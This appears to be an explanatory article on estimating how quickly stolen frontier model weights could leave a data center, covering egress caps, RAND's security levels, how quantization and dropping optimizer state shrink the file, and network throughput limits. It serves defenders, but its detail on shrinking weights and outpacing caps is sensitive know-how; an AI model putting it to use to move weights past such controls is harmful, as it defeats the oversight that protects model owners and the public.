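# Estimating exfiltration time for frontier model weights from file size and link capacity

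## What is being estimated, and why file size matters

Exfiltration time is the time a thief needs to move stolen data out of a protected computer network. For a frontier AI model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its day, the data is a very large file of model weights. Dividing the file's size by the speed at which data can leave the data center gives a first estimate of how long the theft would take, and so of how long defenders would have to notice and stop it.

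A large language model produces text by running its input through a long series of calculations with stored numbers. Engineers call these numbers parameters. Nobody sets them by hand: training adjusts them, a little at a time, over an enormous body of text. "Weights" is the everyday name for the finished set. (Strictly, weights are one kind of parameter and biases another. The research organization RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, uses the word for both, and that is the common usage.)

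The weights file is worth stealing because it holds the result of training in a form that anyone can copy. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief with the weights avoids. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations. This is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them. The thief can then use the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

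Exfiltration is the unauthorized transfer of data out of a protected system, in this case over a network. Egress is all traffic, legitimate or not, that leaves a defined boundary, such as the edge of a data center or of a smaller secured enclave inside it. An egress cap is an enforced maximum on that traffic. Operators can set it as a rate, in bits per second, or as a volume, in bytes per day.

### Why weights differ from other secrets

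Most stolen data is small enough that a cap on outbound data hardly slows the thief. Under a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, a 16-character password takes about 14 millionths of a second to send, a 100-megabyte code repository takes a minute and a half, and a 10-gigabyte mail archive takes under two and a half hours. A 2-terabyte weight file takes 20 days. These sizes are only illustrations.

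Ryan Greenblatt built a proposal on this contrast in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He argued that an upload limit does little to protect dissidents' emails or a company's source code but might help protect model weights. The same contrast exists within an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) found that the research ideas behind the models lack a natural "size defense". For example, the attention mechanism that nearly all current language models rely on is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call, which no upload limit would stop.

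For a large file, the cap gives an assurance that most security measures don't, because it doesn't depend on a guess about what the attacker will do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model output, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network connections, however clever the attack. This assurance holds only if the cap covers every link, including any the operator might forget.

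A tenth of a stolen mail archive is still worth reading, but RAND thought it unclear whether a small share of a model's weights, such as 1 percent, has any use. RAND also warned that this judgment may change, and that with some model designs a quarter of the file might already give dangerous capabilities.

### The formula and its units

The estimate is one division:

**T = S / R**

S is the file size, the number of bytes the thief must transfer to have a usable copy. R is the usable rate, the part of the outbound capacity that the thief can use to send weight data. T is the transfer time, from the first byte to the last. A thief may accept fewer bits per parameter than the owner stores, which reduces S, and R is usually lower than the link's nominal speed.

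The most common mistake is confusing bits with bytes. Storage sizes are in bytes and network speeds are in bits, and the abbreviations GB (gigabyte) and Gb (gigabit, also written Gbit) differ only in the capital B. A byte is eight bits, so mixing them up makes the estimate wrong by a factor of eight.

RAND describes an interface that lets researchers take 400 KB an hour out of a secured server, and gives this rate as "about 100 bits per second". The correct figure is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. The error makes no practical difference there, since a 2 TB file would take about 570 years even at the correct rate, but confusing bits with bytes matters at higher speeds. A defender who reads a limit of 1 gigabyte per second as 1 gigabit per second will expect a 2 TB theft to take 4.4 hours, when it would take 33 minutes.

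A smaller discrepancy comes from the two meanings of "terabyte". A decimal terabyte is 10¹² bytes, but some software reports tebibytes, of 2⁴⁰ bytes each, often under the same label. A tebibyte is about 10 percent larger than a decimal terabyte, and for gigabytes the gap is about 7 percent. Network speeds are decimal, so the arithmetic is simpler if file sizes are too. A file listed as "2 TB" that is really 2 tebibytes takes 4.9 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second instead of 4.4. That error is tolerable in a rough estimate, unlike the eightfold one.

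One conversion does most of the work. A link at 1 gigabit per second carries 1,000,000,000 bits each second. Division by eight gives 125 megabytes per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the link carries 10.8 terabytes a day. Everything else scales from there:

| Steady rate | Bytes per second | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 125 kB | 10.8 GB |
| 9.26 Mbit/s | 1.16 MB | 100 GB |
| 100 Mbit/s | 12.5 MB | 1.08 TB |
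| 1 Gbit/s | 125 MB | 10.8 TB |
| 10 Gbit/s | 1.25 GB | 108 TB |

The standard example is a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, which makes a 2 TB file. This is a round number consistent with RAND's description of frontier models "reaching terabytes", not the size of a particular company's model. The file contains 16 trillion bits, so transferring it takes 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) at 1 Gbit/s, or 20 days at 100 GB a day.

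The second figure is 108 times the first for the same file. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could start after the evening shift leaves and finish before midnight. Under the cap, the transfer has to run through nearly three weeks of working days, and staff could see it in the logs on each of them if they check.

### Where the argument came from

RAND published an interim report on weight security in 2023 and the full one in 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report assumes that frontier models are large and expected to grow, which makes their theft "easier to monitor or prevent". It sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last, and the upper three include limits on output.

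SL3 is meant to defend against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. One way it allows staff to run their own code on the weights is on a server whose total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. SL4, meant to defend against the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, extends the limit to every continuous connection and enforces it in hardware. The suggested limit at this level is 5 percent a year. SL5, meant to protect the most valuable targets of the most capable states, keeps the SL4 controls and adds the option of storing the weights on a fully isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB may leave per month.

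If the limit is a share of the weights, file size cancels out of the formula. At 1 percent a year, the whole file takes 100 years to exfiltrate, and at 5 percent it takes 20, whether the model is 2 TB or 20 TB. The time is proportional to file size when the limit is in gigabytes, so at 50 GB a month the 2 TB example takes 40 months. RAND advised a large safety margin on these numbers, assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth as much data as the file takes up in memory. That would cut the 20 years at SL4 to two years or less.

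RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits were worth imposing. Some called them an extremely useful tool that leaves legitimate work almost untouched, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to apply without severe harm to legitimate use. Greenblatt's post is relevant to this dispute because it compares the amount of output a company must send its customers with the size of its best model. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply stop attackers from extracting the weights without getting past the data center's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that the approach would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. These are one researcher's guesses, and he said that he was not a security expert, that the post took about four hours to write, and that the basic idea was probably already well known.

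The first prominent adoption came a year later, on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 new security controls and describes them as more unusual and experimental than the rest. They limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights. If unusual bandwidth use points to a theft, security systems can block the traffic. To install the controls, Anthropic also had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says helped detection and response more generally.

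Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the limit, so nobody outside the company can put it into T = S / R. The stated aim was to reach, over time, limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before detection, even after compromising much of the company's systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic's egress limiting as a form of "strong guarantees on exfiltration", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made for it in May 2025.

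Anthropic's aim depends on detection. A slow transfer gives defenders time to respond, but if nobody is watching, the thief just finishes later. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), named after RAND's highest security level, has a more ambitious aim. It calls for hardware limits so tight that a theft cannot succeed within any acceptable period "even if attempts go undetected". It says this requires the model to be much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that operators need other controls where it isn't. Both aims use the same formula but require very different values of T. Twenty days may be plenty for a security team that reacts within hours, but it is close to worthless as a barrier when nobody is watching.

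### What the estimate leaves out

T starts when the first byte of the weights crosses the boundary, so it excludes everything a thief must do before that, such as breaking into the network and gaining access to the machines that hold the weights. Those steps may well take longer than the transfer. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, the skilled and patient intruders who often work for states, stay in place for years before anyone discovers them. So whether T is 4.4 hours or 20 days, the whole operation takes longer than that, and the defenders may have had chances to catch it before the transfer began.

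The formula also doesn't cover theft on physical media. A 2 TB drive fits in a shirt pocket, and no network cap applies to it. RAND's catalog of 38 ways to attack a model's weights has a separate category for physical access, which ranges from planted devices to armed break-ins and calls for different defenses, such as guards, searches, and bans on personal electronics. If data has to leave RAND's isolated SL5 network on a physical device, the device may hold at most 1 percent of the full weights, which is 20 GB for the 2 TB example. Greenblatt deliberately left physical theft out of his 25 percent estimate. He thinks forcing thieves to resort to it would already be a big win.

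A cap also protects only the copies behind it. If a second copy of the weights is on a less guarded server, the relevant R is that server's. An intruder who controls the data center may not need to take the file at all, since they can run the model where it is. Greenblatt thought this would probably be much less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems.

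## From parameter count to file size

The size of a model's file depends on how many parameters it holds and how many bits it uses for each. With N parameters at b bits each, and eight bits to a byte:

**S = N × b / 8 + overhead**

Before overhead, the 2-trillion-parameter example takes up 4 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 2 TB at 8 bits and 1 TB at 4 bits. The overhead comes from the scaling factors that low-precision formats need and from layers that the developer keeps at higher precision. Companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish N or b, so RAND suggests estimating the ratio of file size to parameter count from open models, whose files anyone can measure.

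### What each format stores

Most weights are close to zero, such as 0.0137 or −0.0042. A floating-point format stores each one in a form similar to scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, a few bits for the exponent (how large the number is) and the rest for the fraction (its digits). With fewer bits, the developer has to round each weight more coarsely.

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The older FP16 splits its bits differently but produces a file of the same size.

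FP8, an 8-bit format, has only 256 bit patterns. A common version, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, covers a much narrower range of values than BF16. To compensate, the software divides the weights into blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block. Multiplying a stored number by its block's factor gives the approximate weight.

The usual 4-bit floating-point format uses its 16 bit patterns to represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with either sign. Because so few values are available, only a small block of weights can share a scaling factor, and smaller blocks mean more factors to store. A factor of s bits shared by g weights adds s/g bits to each weight. In the MXFP4 format, 32 weights share an 8-bit factor, which brings the total to 4.25 bits per weight. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and needs about 4.5 bits per weight.

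| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Scaling factors | Bits per parameter | 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | none | 16 | 4 TB |
| FP8, in 128 × 128 blocks | 1 + 4 + 3 | 32 bits per 16,384 weights | 8.002 | 2 TB |
| MXFP4 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 8 bits per 32 weights | 4.25 | 1.06 TB |

### DeepSeek-V3, predicted and measured

The formula can be checked against the weight files for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of the parameters, but the files have to hold all of them. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the weight files use the FP8 format, with a 32-bit scaling factor for every block of 128 by 128 weights. At one byte per parameter, the first prediction is 671 GB.

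The software developer Willison (2024), in *Calculating the size of all LFS files in a repo*, added up the sizes of the published files and got 687.9 GB, which is 17 GB more than the first prediction.

Most of that gap comes from an extra module in the files that the headline count leaves out. DeepSeek used it during training to predict one more token ahead. DeepSeek's model card lists 14 billion parameters for the module, which brings the total in the files to 685 billion. The weight-file documentation lists only 11.5 billion parameters of the module's own. The module also shares two tables with the main model, each with 0.9 billion parameters: the embedding, which turns tokens into numbers, and the output head, which turns the final numbers into probabilities for the next token. The model card's higher count suggests that the files contain a second copy of both tables.

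Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in precision. According to the technical report, DeepSeek kept the embedding, the output head, the gating (the part that picks experts for each token) and some smaller pieces at higher precision. Two copies each of the embedding and output head come to 3.6 billion parameters. The gating adds 0.1 billion, from 256 experts × 7,168 numbers × 58 layers. At 16 bits, each of these 3.7 billion parameters takes one byte more than in FP8. There are also about 42 million scaling factors, at four bytes each.

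| Part of the estimate | Size |
|---|---|
| 685 billion parameters at one byte | 685.0 GB |
| Second byte for the tables and gating | 3.7 GB |
| Scaling factors | 0.2 GB |
| **Predicted total** | **688.9 GB** |
| **Willison's total** | **687.9 GB** |

Rounding could easily explain the remaining 0.15 percent difference. Willison's script added up 163 file sizes, each rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigabyte. For example, DeepSeek's repository for the chat version of the model lists its first file as 5.23 GB, which would count as 5.2 GB in such a sum.

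In the technical report's list of parts that stay at higher precision, "attention operators" refers to the precision of a calculation, not the precision at which the file stores the attention weights. By the report's dimensions, the attention layers have about 11 billion parameters. Storing them at 16 bits would bring the files to about 700 GB, which exceeds Willison's total by more than rounding could explain.

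The two meanings of "gigabyte" also affect reported model sizes. Willison (2025) listed an updated release of DeepSeek-V3 at 641 GB. The files were almost certainly the same size as before, despite the smaller figure, because 641 binary gigabytes equal 688 decimal gigabytes.

These corrections have little effect on exfiltration time. Omitting them all makes the estimate 2.5 percent too low, whereas assuming 16 bits per parameter would have given 1,342 GB, almost twice the real size.

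Overhead takes up a larger share of a 4-bit file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models whose expert layers use MXFP4. In the larger model, these layers hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters and take up 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter. If the other 2.1 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB, for a total of 65.2 GB. The published size is 60.8 GiB, or 65.3 GB. A flat 4 bits per parameter gives 58.4 GB, about a tenth too low.

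For the smaller model, with 20.9 billion parameters, the same method gives 13.8 GB, compared with the published 13.7 GB, while a flat 4 bits per parameter gives only 10.5 GB. The flat estimate is less accurate here because the layers outside the experts make up a larger share of a small model. In a model with trillions of parameters, their share would probably be much smaller, so 4.25 to 4.5 bits per parameter would be a reasonable estimate for the whole file.

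### Training checkpoints are larger

A training checkpoint is usually larger than the serving copy, which is the copy of the model used to answer users' questions. The training software saves checkpoints regularly so that the run can resume after a failure. Besides the weights, a checkpoint includes the state of the optimizer, the procedure that calculates how much to adjust each weight.

AdamW, a standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. The "first moment" tracks recent gradients, which indicate the direction and size of the adjustments needed to fit the training data, and the "second moment" tracks their squares. Training at low precision also needs a master copy of the weights, usually at 32 bits, because many adjustments are too small to change an 8-bit or 16-bit number.

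| Stored for each parameter | AdamW, all at 32 bits | AdamW as DeepSeek-V3 used it |
|---|---|---|
| Master weight | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| First moment | 4 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Second moment | 4 bytes | 2 bytes |
| **Total** | **12 bytes** | **8 bytes** |
| **Total for 671 billion parameters** | **8.1 TB** | **5.4 TB** |

DeepSeek cut the moments to 16 bits and reported no observable loss of performance. Its master weights and moments still take eight times as much space as weights stored at one byte each. Some checkpoints also contain the low-precision working copy, which adds one or two bytes per parameter. Other optimizers need less state. Muon, for example, keeps one running average for most weights where AdamW keeps two. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists Muon among the features of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026.

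A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state. At 100 GB a day, an 8.1 TB checkpoint would take about 80 days to transfer, but the DeepSeek-V3 weights alone would take less than a week. A defender who used the checkpoint's size would therefore greatly overestimate the time available. The checkpoint also contains the weights, so it needs as much protection as the serving copy.

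### The smallest useful copy

For the same reason, S should be the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to the thief. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that the main model works normally without the extra prediction module. Leaving that module out, the formula gives about 673 GB, which is already a little less than the size of the published files.

The choice of format makes a bigger difference. If a developer already serves a 4-bit copy of its model, an estimate based on 16 bits overstates the transfer time fourfold, or 3.8-fold with scaling factors included. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, transferring the 2-trillion-parameter example takes 40 days at 16 bits and under 11 days in MXFP4.

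Serving at 4 bits is now common among open models. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), which tested gpt-oss-120b through two providers, reports that all its endpoints served the MXFP4 weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, the model card reproduced in Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 8 bits as the main format of the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The chat model, which most people would prefer, has its experts at 4 bits and is therefore the smaller file.

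A developer may keep the same model in several file sizes. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes a family of small open models released in 16-, 8-, 6-, 4- and 3-bit formats. If a company stores its models this way, the estimate has to start from the smallest copy a thief would want.

Other people also make smaller copies. Willison reported that within hours of the updated DeepSeek-V3 release, a 4-bit version was available at 352 GB, compared with 641 GB for the original, and a developer had it running on a $9,499 desktop computer. The file shrank by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2, again because of the overhead of the 4-bit format. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists a repackaged gpt-oss-120b at 63,387,346,208 bytes, about 3 percent less than OpenAI's own files. NVIDIA (2026) published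 a 4-bit version of an updated DeepSeek-V4-Pro in August. Even if a company serves only 8-bit or 16-bit weights, a thief may therefore not need a file that large.

How much quality a model loses at 4 bits is less certain. Some evidence comes from comparing training loss, a measure of prediction error, across formats. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and found that loss was 0.29 percent higher with FP8 than with BF16, and 0.61 percent higher with MXFP4. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) used the gpt-oss-20b architecture and reported a final loss of 3.3350 with MXFP4 and 3.3283 with BF16, a difference of 0.2 percent. Both models are far smaller than frontier models, and a small increase in average loss can hide larger failures on particular tasks. Still, it would be risky for a defender to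 assume that a 4-bit copy is worthless.

### Allowing for further shrinking

A thief might be able to make the file smaller still before sending it. The estimate doesn't need to say how. It only needs a divisor, k, the number of times smaller the transferred data is than the copy used to calculate S:

**T = S / (k × R)**

For the standard 2 TB file, the times fall as follows:

| k | Data to transfer | Time at 100 GB a day | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
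|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 TB | 20 days | 4.4 hours |
| 2 | 1 TB | 10 days | 2.2 hours |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5 days | 1.1 hours |
| 10 | 200 GB | 2 days | 27 minutes |

The last row corresponds to RAND's tenfold safety margin. To restore the original 20 days, the defender would have to lower the cap from 100 GB a day to 10 GB.

A value of k means little without the precision of the file it was measured from. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits already shrinks the file almost fourfold. A defender who applies a k measured from a 16-bit file to a 4-bit file counts that reduction twice and will expect the theft to finish much sooner than it could. Starting from a 16-bit file with k = 1 is the more dangerous mistake, because it leaves out the reduction and so overestimates how long the theft would take.

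### Small files that still matter

File size gives a fine-tuning adapter no real protection against exfiltration, because adapters commonly take up only tens to hundreds of megabytes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves, for example to make it better at a company's own legal or medical work. Developers often train one because it is much cheaper than adjusting the whole model.

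They are small because of how the most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents a change to the model. A table of 7,168 by 7,168 weights has 51.4 million entries. LoRA leaves the table as it is and learns two thin tables, one of 7,168 by r and one of r by 7,168, whose product is added to the original. With r = 16, the pair has 229,376 entries, less than half a percent of the full table. Doing this for four such tables in each of 61 layers takes 56 million parameters, or 112 MB at 16 bits. (The width and number of layers match DeepSeek-V3, but the rest is an illustration.)

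Under a cap of 100 GB a day, spread evenly, the 112 MB adapter takes 97 seconds to send. At 1 Gbit/s it takes less than one second. Even RAND's limit of 50 GB a month for its most secure network is enough to send more than 400 adapters of this size.

An adapter does nothing without the model it modifies, so stealing the adapter alone does less damage when that model is also secret. But a company may run a public model such as gpt-oss-120b with an adapter trained on its own confidential data, and then the adapter is the only part of the weights that isn't already public. To make the theft of the 112 MB adapter last 20 days, the company would need to cap outbound data at 5.6 MB a day, roughly a million words of plain English text shared among all its users.

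## From link capacity to the rate at which data leaves

The usable rate, R, is the rate of the slowest stage in the transfer from the stored file to the thief. A server reads the file from storage and sends it to its network card. The internal network carries it to the boundary of the data center, an outside network carries it to the receiver, and the receiver writes it to storage.

### The slowest stage

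This rule assumes that the stages run at the same time, so that the receiver writes one part of the file while the next part crosses the network. If each stage waits for the previous one to finish, the times add up instead. Fang, Stitt and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Data Movement*, give a formula for each case. With r₁ for reading, r₂ for crossing the network and r₃ for writing:

**Stages at the same time: T = S / (smallest of r₁, r₂, r₃)**

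**Stages in turn: T = S / r₁ + S / r₂ + S / r₃**

In their example, the source reads at 25 Gbit/s, the crossing runs at 70 Gbit/s and the destination writes at 20 Gbit/s. At these speeds, the 2 TB file takes 13 minutes if the stages overlap and 28 minutes if they don't. A defender should assume the stages overlap, since that gives the shorter time. With three stages, the time without overlap is at most three times the time with it.

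The capacities of equipment working in parallel within a stage add up. Four servers, each with a 25 Gbit/s network card, can together send 100 Gbit/s if the storage and the links can keep up. The estimate should therefore use the smallest of the stage totals, after adding up the capacity within each stage.

The bottleneck is often in an unexpected place. In February 2026, Melo, Gamboa and colleagues changed the network settings on servers at several American sites that handle data from the Large Hadron Collider, and measured transfers before and after (*WLCG Mini-Capability Challenge*, 2026). At the University of Nebraska, which had fast servers and fast storage, file transfers rose from 60 to 90 Gbit/s. In San Diego, test traffic that bypassed the disks rose from 20 to 90 Gbit/s, but real file transfers didn't speed up because the storage limited them. At Vanderbilt University, the 25 Gbit/s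 network card was already the limit, and the new settings made transfers slower. A later test between the American site NET2 and Prague was limited by the route. Both ends had 400 Gbit/s connections, but the traffic took the shortest path, a single 100 Gbit/s link.

Research facilities publish enough figures to give typical capacities for most stages. Storage speeds vary widely. *Automated, Reliable, and Efficient Continental-Scale Replication of 7.3 Petabytes* (Lacinski, Liming and colleagues, 2024) describes copying a climate archive from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to Argonne and Oak Ridge. Livermore's file system could supply only about 13 Gbit/s, while the same data moved between Argonne and Oak Ridge at up to 64 Gbit/s. At the facility boundary, MGHPCC's *NET2 and NESE Debut at SC25 Network Research Exhibition* describes a Massachusetts research data center with two outside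 links capable of 400 Gbit/s each. Beyond the boundary, ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, lists speeds of up to 1.6 Tbit/s in 2026.

| Stage | Example | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Livermore's file system | 13 Gbit/s |
| Storage | Oak Ridge to Argonne, fastest observed | 64 Gbit/s |
| Network card | Three transfer machines in Fang and colleagues | 10, 25 and 100 Gbit/s |
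| Link between an organization's own sites | ITER fusion project, France | 2 × 400 Gbit/s |
| Boundary | Massachusetts research data center | 2 × 400 Gbit/s |
| Outside network | ESnet | up to 1,600 Gbit/s |

The 10 Gbit/s machine is a small workstation that costs about $5,500, so high transfer speeds don't require rare equipment. AI companies rarely publish the capacity of their outside links. If an uncapped path could carry 100 Gbit/s from end to end, the 2 TB file would transfer in under three minutes.

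A thief's receiving machine may well be the slowest stage, but the defender can't know that, so a cautious estimate uses only the stages the defender controls.

### Protocol overhead

Headers and other overhead use part of a link's capacity. Most bulk transfers use TCP, the protocol that splits data into packets, checks that they arrive and resends the ones that don't. A standard packet is 1,500 bytes. The IP header, which holds the addresses, takes up 20 bytes and the TCP header another 20, leaving 1,460 for the file. Ethernet then adds 38 bytes around each packet: a 14-byte header, a 4-byte checksum, an 8-byte signal that marks the start, and a gap equal to 12 bytes of transmission time before the next packet.

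**1,460 / 1,538 = 94.9 percent**

A 1 Gbit/s link therefore delivers about 949 Mbit/s of file data, and the 2 TB file takes 4.7 hours instead of 4.4. According to teaching slides from the University of South Carolina, many fast networks allow packets of 9,000 bytes, which reduce the overhead. With these packets, 8,960 of every 9,038 bytes sent are file data, or 99.1 percent. The correction is so small that a defender can usually leave it out. Doing so makes the estimated time slightly too short, which is safer than making it too long.

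### Distance and lost packets

Distance can slow a TCP connection far more than headers do. The sender may have only a limited amount of unconfirmed data on its way at any moment, called the window. Once it has sent a full window, it has to wait for the receiver's confirmation, which takes one round trip. Slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory give the resulting limit:

**rate = window / round-trip time**

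The original version of TCP allowed a window of at most 64 KiB. With a round trip of 80 milliseconds, roughly that of a path across the United States, that window limits throughput to about 6.6 Mbit/s, however fast the link is. At that speed the 2 TB file takes 28 days to transfer.

Modern systems allow much larger windows. Sarpkaya, Francini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks*, give 16 MB as the default buffer limit on Linux, which allows 1.6 Gbit/s over the same 80-millisecond round trip. ESnet recommends maximum buffers of 32 to 128 MB, and calculates that one connection needs 120 MB to reach 10 Gbit/s with a round trip of 100 milliseconds. When ESnet doubled the maximum from 32 to 64 MB on a 75-millisecond path, throughput nearly doubled, as the formula predicts. The limit also applies to each connection separately,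 and ordinary transfer software opens many at once. Defenders therefore cannot rely on distance alone to slow exfiltration.

Lost packets can impose another limit. Traditional TCP treats a loss as a sign of congestion and slows down. Mathis, Semke and colleagues (1997), in *The Macroscopic Behavior of the TCP Congestion Avoidance Algorithm*, modeled how this affects a long transfer:

**rate = (segment size / round-trip time) × C / √p**

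The segment size is the amount of file data in one packet, and p is the share of packets lost. C is a constant close to 1 that depends on the pattern of losses and how often the receiver confirms receipt.

The square root comes from the way the window grows and shrinks. Traditional TCP adds one packet to the window in each round trip and halves the window when it detects a loss. If losses come at regular intervals, the window climbs from W/2 to W packets over W/2 round trips between losses. Its average over that cycle is 3W/4, so the sender sends 3W²/8 packets per cycle. A loss rate of p means one loss every 1/p packets, so 3W²/8 = 1/p. Solving for W gives an average window of √(3/2) / √p packets, which makes C about 1.22.

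If a path loses one packet in 10,000, with 1,460-byte segments and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, the average window is 122 packets and the rate is about 18 Mbit/s. At that rate, one connection would take ten days to send the 2 TB file, even over a 10 Gbit/s link. To fill that link, the connection could lose only about one packet in 3 billion, which is less than one loss in two copies of the file.

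The model has a limited scope. It covers light to moderate losses, and it assumes that the receiver's window is large enough and that the sender never runs out of data or stalls while waiting for a confirmation. It also describes only the traditional way of reacting to loss, and the most common methods today work differently:

- CUBIC has been the default on Linux since 2006, according to *An Asymptotic Approximation of TCP CUBIC* (2015), which derives a separate throughput formula for it. CUBIC still slows down after a loss, but by less than half, and its window then recovers along a curve that depends on the time since the loss.
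- BBR, which Google developed, estimates how fast the path can deliver data and sends at about that rate. *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) reports that the original tests of BBR found almost no effect on throughput below 5 percent loss, and a large one above 10 percent. At 5 percent, the formula for traditional TCP would give 0.8 Mbit/s in the example above, although losses that heavy are outside its intended range.

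Sarpkaya and colleagues found that BBRv3 slows down as losses become more frequent, while BBRv1 is much less sensitive to them. On an 80 Gbit/s circuit, ten BBRv1 connections sustained the full rate, but ten CUBIC connections didn't. *TCP Limitation Models*, a page by the European research network GÉANT, says that some of the people behind the original model have proposed abandoning such formulas, partly because they don't fit BBR. The 1997 formula can help explain why an old transfer was slow, but a defender shouldn't use it to predict how long a theft would take.

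### Measured long-distance transfers

Real transfers show how much of a link's capacity people manage to use. In 2020, four American supercomputing centers measured how fast a 4.4 TB dataset moved between them over 100 Gbit/s connections. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (Zheng, Kordas and colleagues, 2025) reports average speeds of 6.0 to 13.4 Gbit/s at first, and 22.6 to 56.7 Gbit/s after the centers had improved their hardware, software and network connections.

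The climate archive from Livermore was slower still. Copying it to both of the other laboratories would have taken two weeks at link speed, but it took 77 days, mainly because of Livermore's file system. Lacinski and colleagues cut the time by reading most files from Livermore only once, then making the second copy from the laboratory that already had them. The archive still left Livermore at an average of only about 10 Gbit/s.

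Well-prepared transfers do much better. In the summer of 2025, engineers from the ITER fusion project sent 176 TB from Marseille to San Diego, about 10,000 kilometers, over a 100 Gbit/s link. ESnet (2026) reports an average of 78.2 Gbit/s and a time of just under five and a half hours, which are consistent only if these are binary terabytes. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers moved a petabyte between Argonne and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois in about a day, at 92.4 Gbit/s. The average fell to 72 Gbit/s when the software also checked every file for errors by rereading it at the destination.

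| Transfer | Nominal capacity | Average rate | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore to Argonne and Oak Ridge | 100 Gbit/s or more | about 10 Gbit/s | at most 10% |
| Four centers, at first | 100 Gbit/s | 6.0–13.4 Gbit/s | 6–13% |
| Four centers, after improvements | 100 Gbit/s | 22.6–56.7 Gbit/s | 23–57% |
| Petabyte with error checks | 100 Gbit/s | 72 Gbit/s | 72% |
| Marseille to San Diego | 100 Gbit/s | 78.2 Gbit/s | 78% |
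| Petabyte without error checks | 100 Gbit/s | 92.4 Gbit/s | 92% |

Other results fall near the top of this range. SLAC (2018), a US national laboratory, sent a petabyte of encrypted, error-checked data around a 5,000-mile network loop in 29 hours, an average of 77 Gbit/s. Fang and colleagues report about 84 Gbit/s on an encrypted 100 Gbit/s link at a pharmaceutical company, though Fang works for Zettar, whose transfer software they used. GÉANT's *A Canadian physics team pushes data transfer to a terabit per second* describes the largest figure, a peak of 1.15 Tbit/s between British Columbia and St. Louis during a demonstration in November 2025.

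The transfer rate also depends on how the data is divided into files. Zheng and colleagues sent 500 GB from Argonne to a center in California at 2 Gbit/s as a single file, and at 46 Gbit/s as 500 files. When the software handled large files in pieces, sending many files was less than twice as fast as sending one. Developers usually store large models as many files (DeepSeek-V3 comes as 163), so a defender has no reason to assume the slow single-file case.

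All of these transfers had cooperative staff at both ends, and a thief might not get close to their speeds. But a thief who used only a tenth of a 100 Gbit/s link would still move the 2 TB file in 27 minutes. The share of capacity a transfer uses also depends on the sender's and receiver's equipment and skill, which can improve without the defender knowing. The defender should therefore assume the full nominal rate and not count on a slower transfer.

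### Caps on outbound data

A deliberate cap makes the boundary the slowest stage. Every transfer among the four supercomputing centers ran at least 60 times faster than a 100 Mbit/s cap would allow, so behind such a cap the speed of disks and network cards hardly matters. A sender can use nearly all of the capped rate. Sarpkaya and colleagues repeatedly sent 1 TB files over circuits capped at 20 Gbit/s, and with BBRv1 and smooth sending, every run achieved well over 90 percent of the ideal speed.

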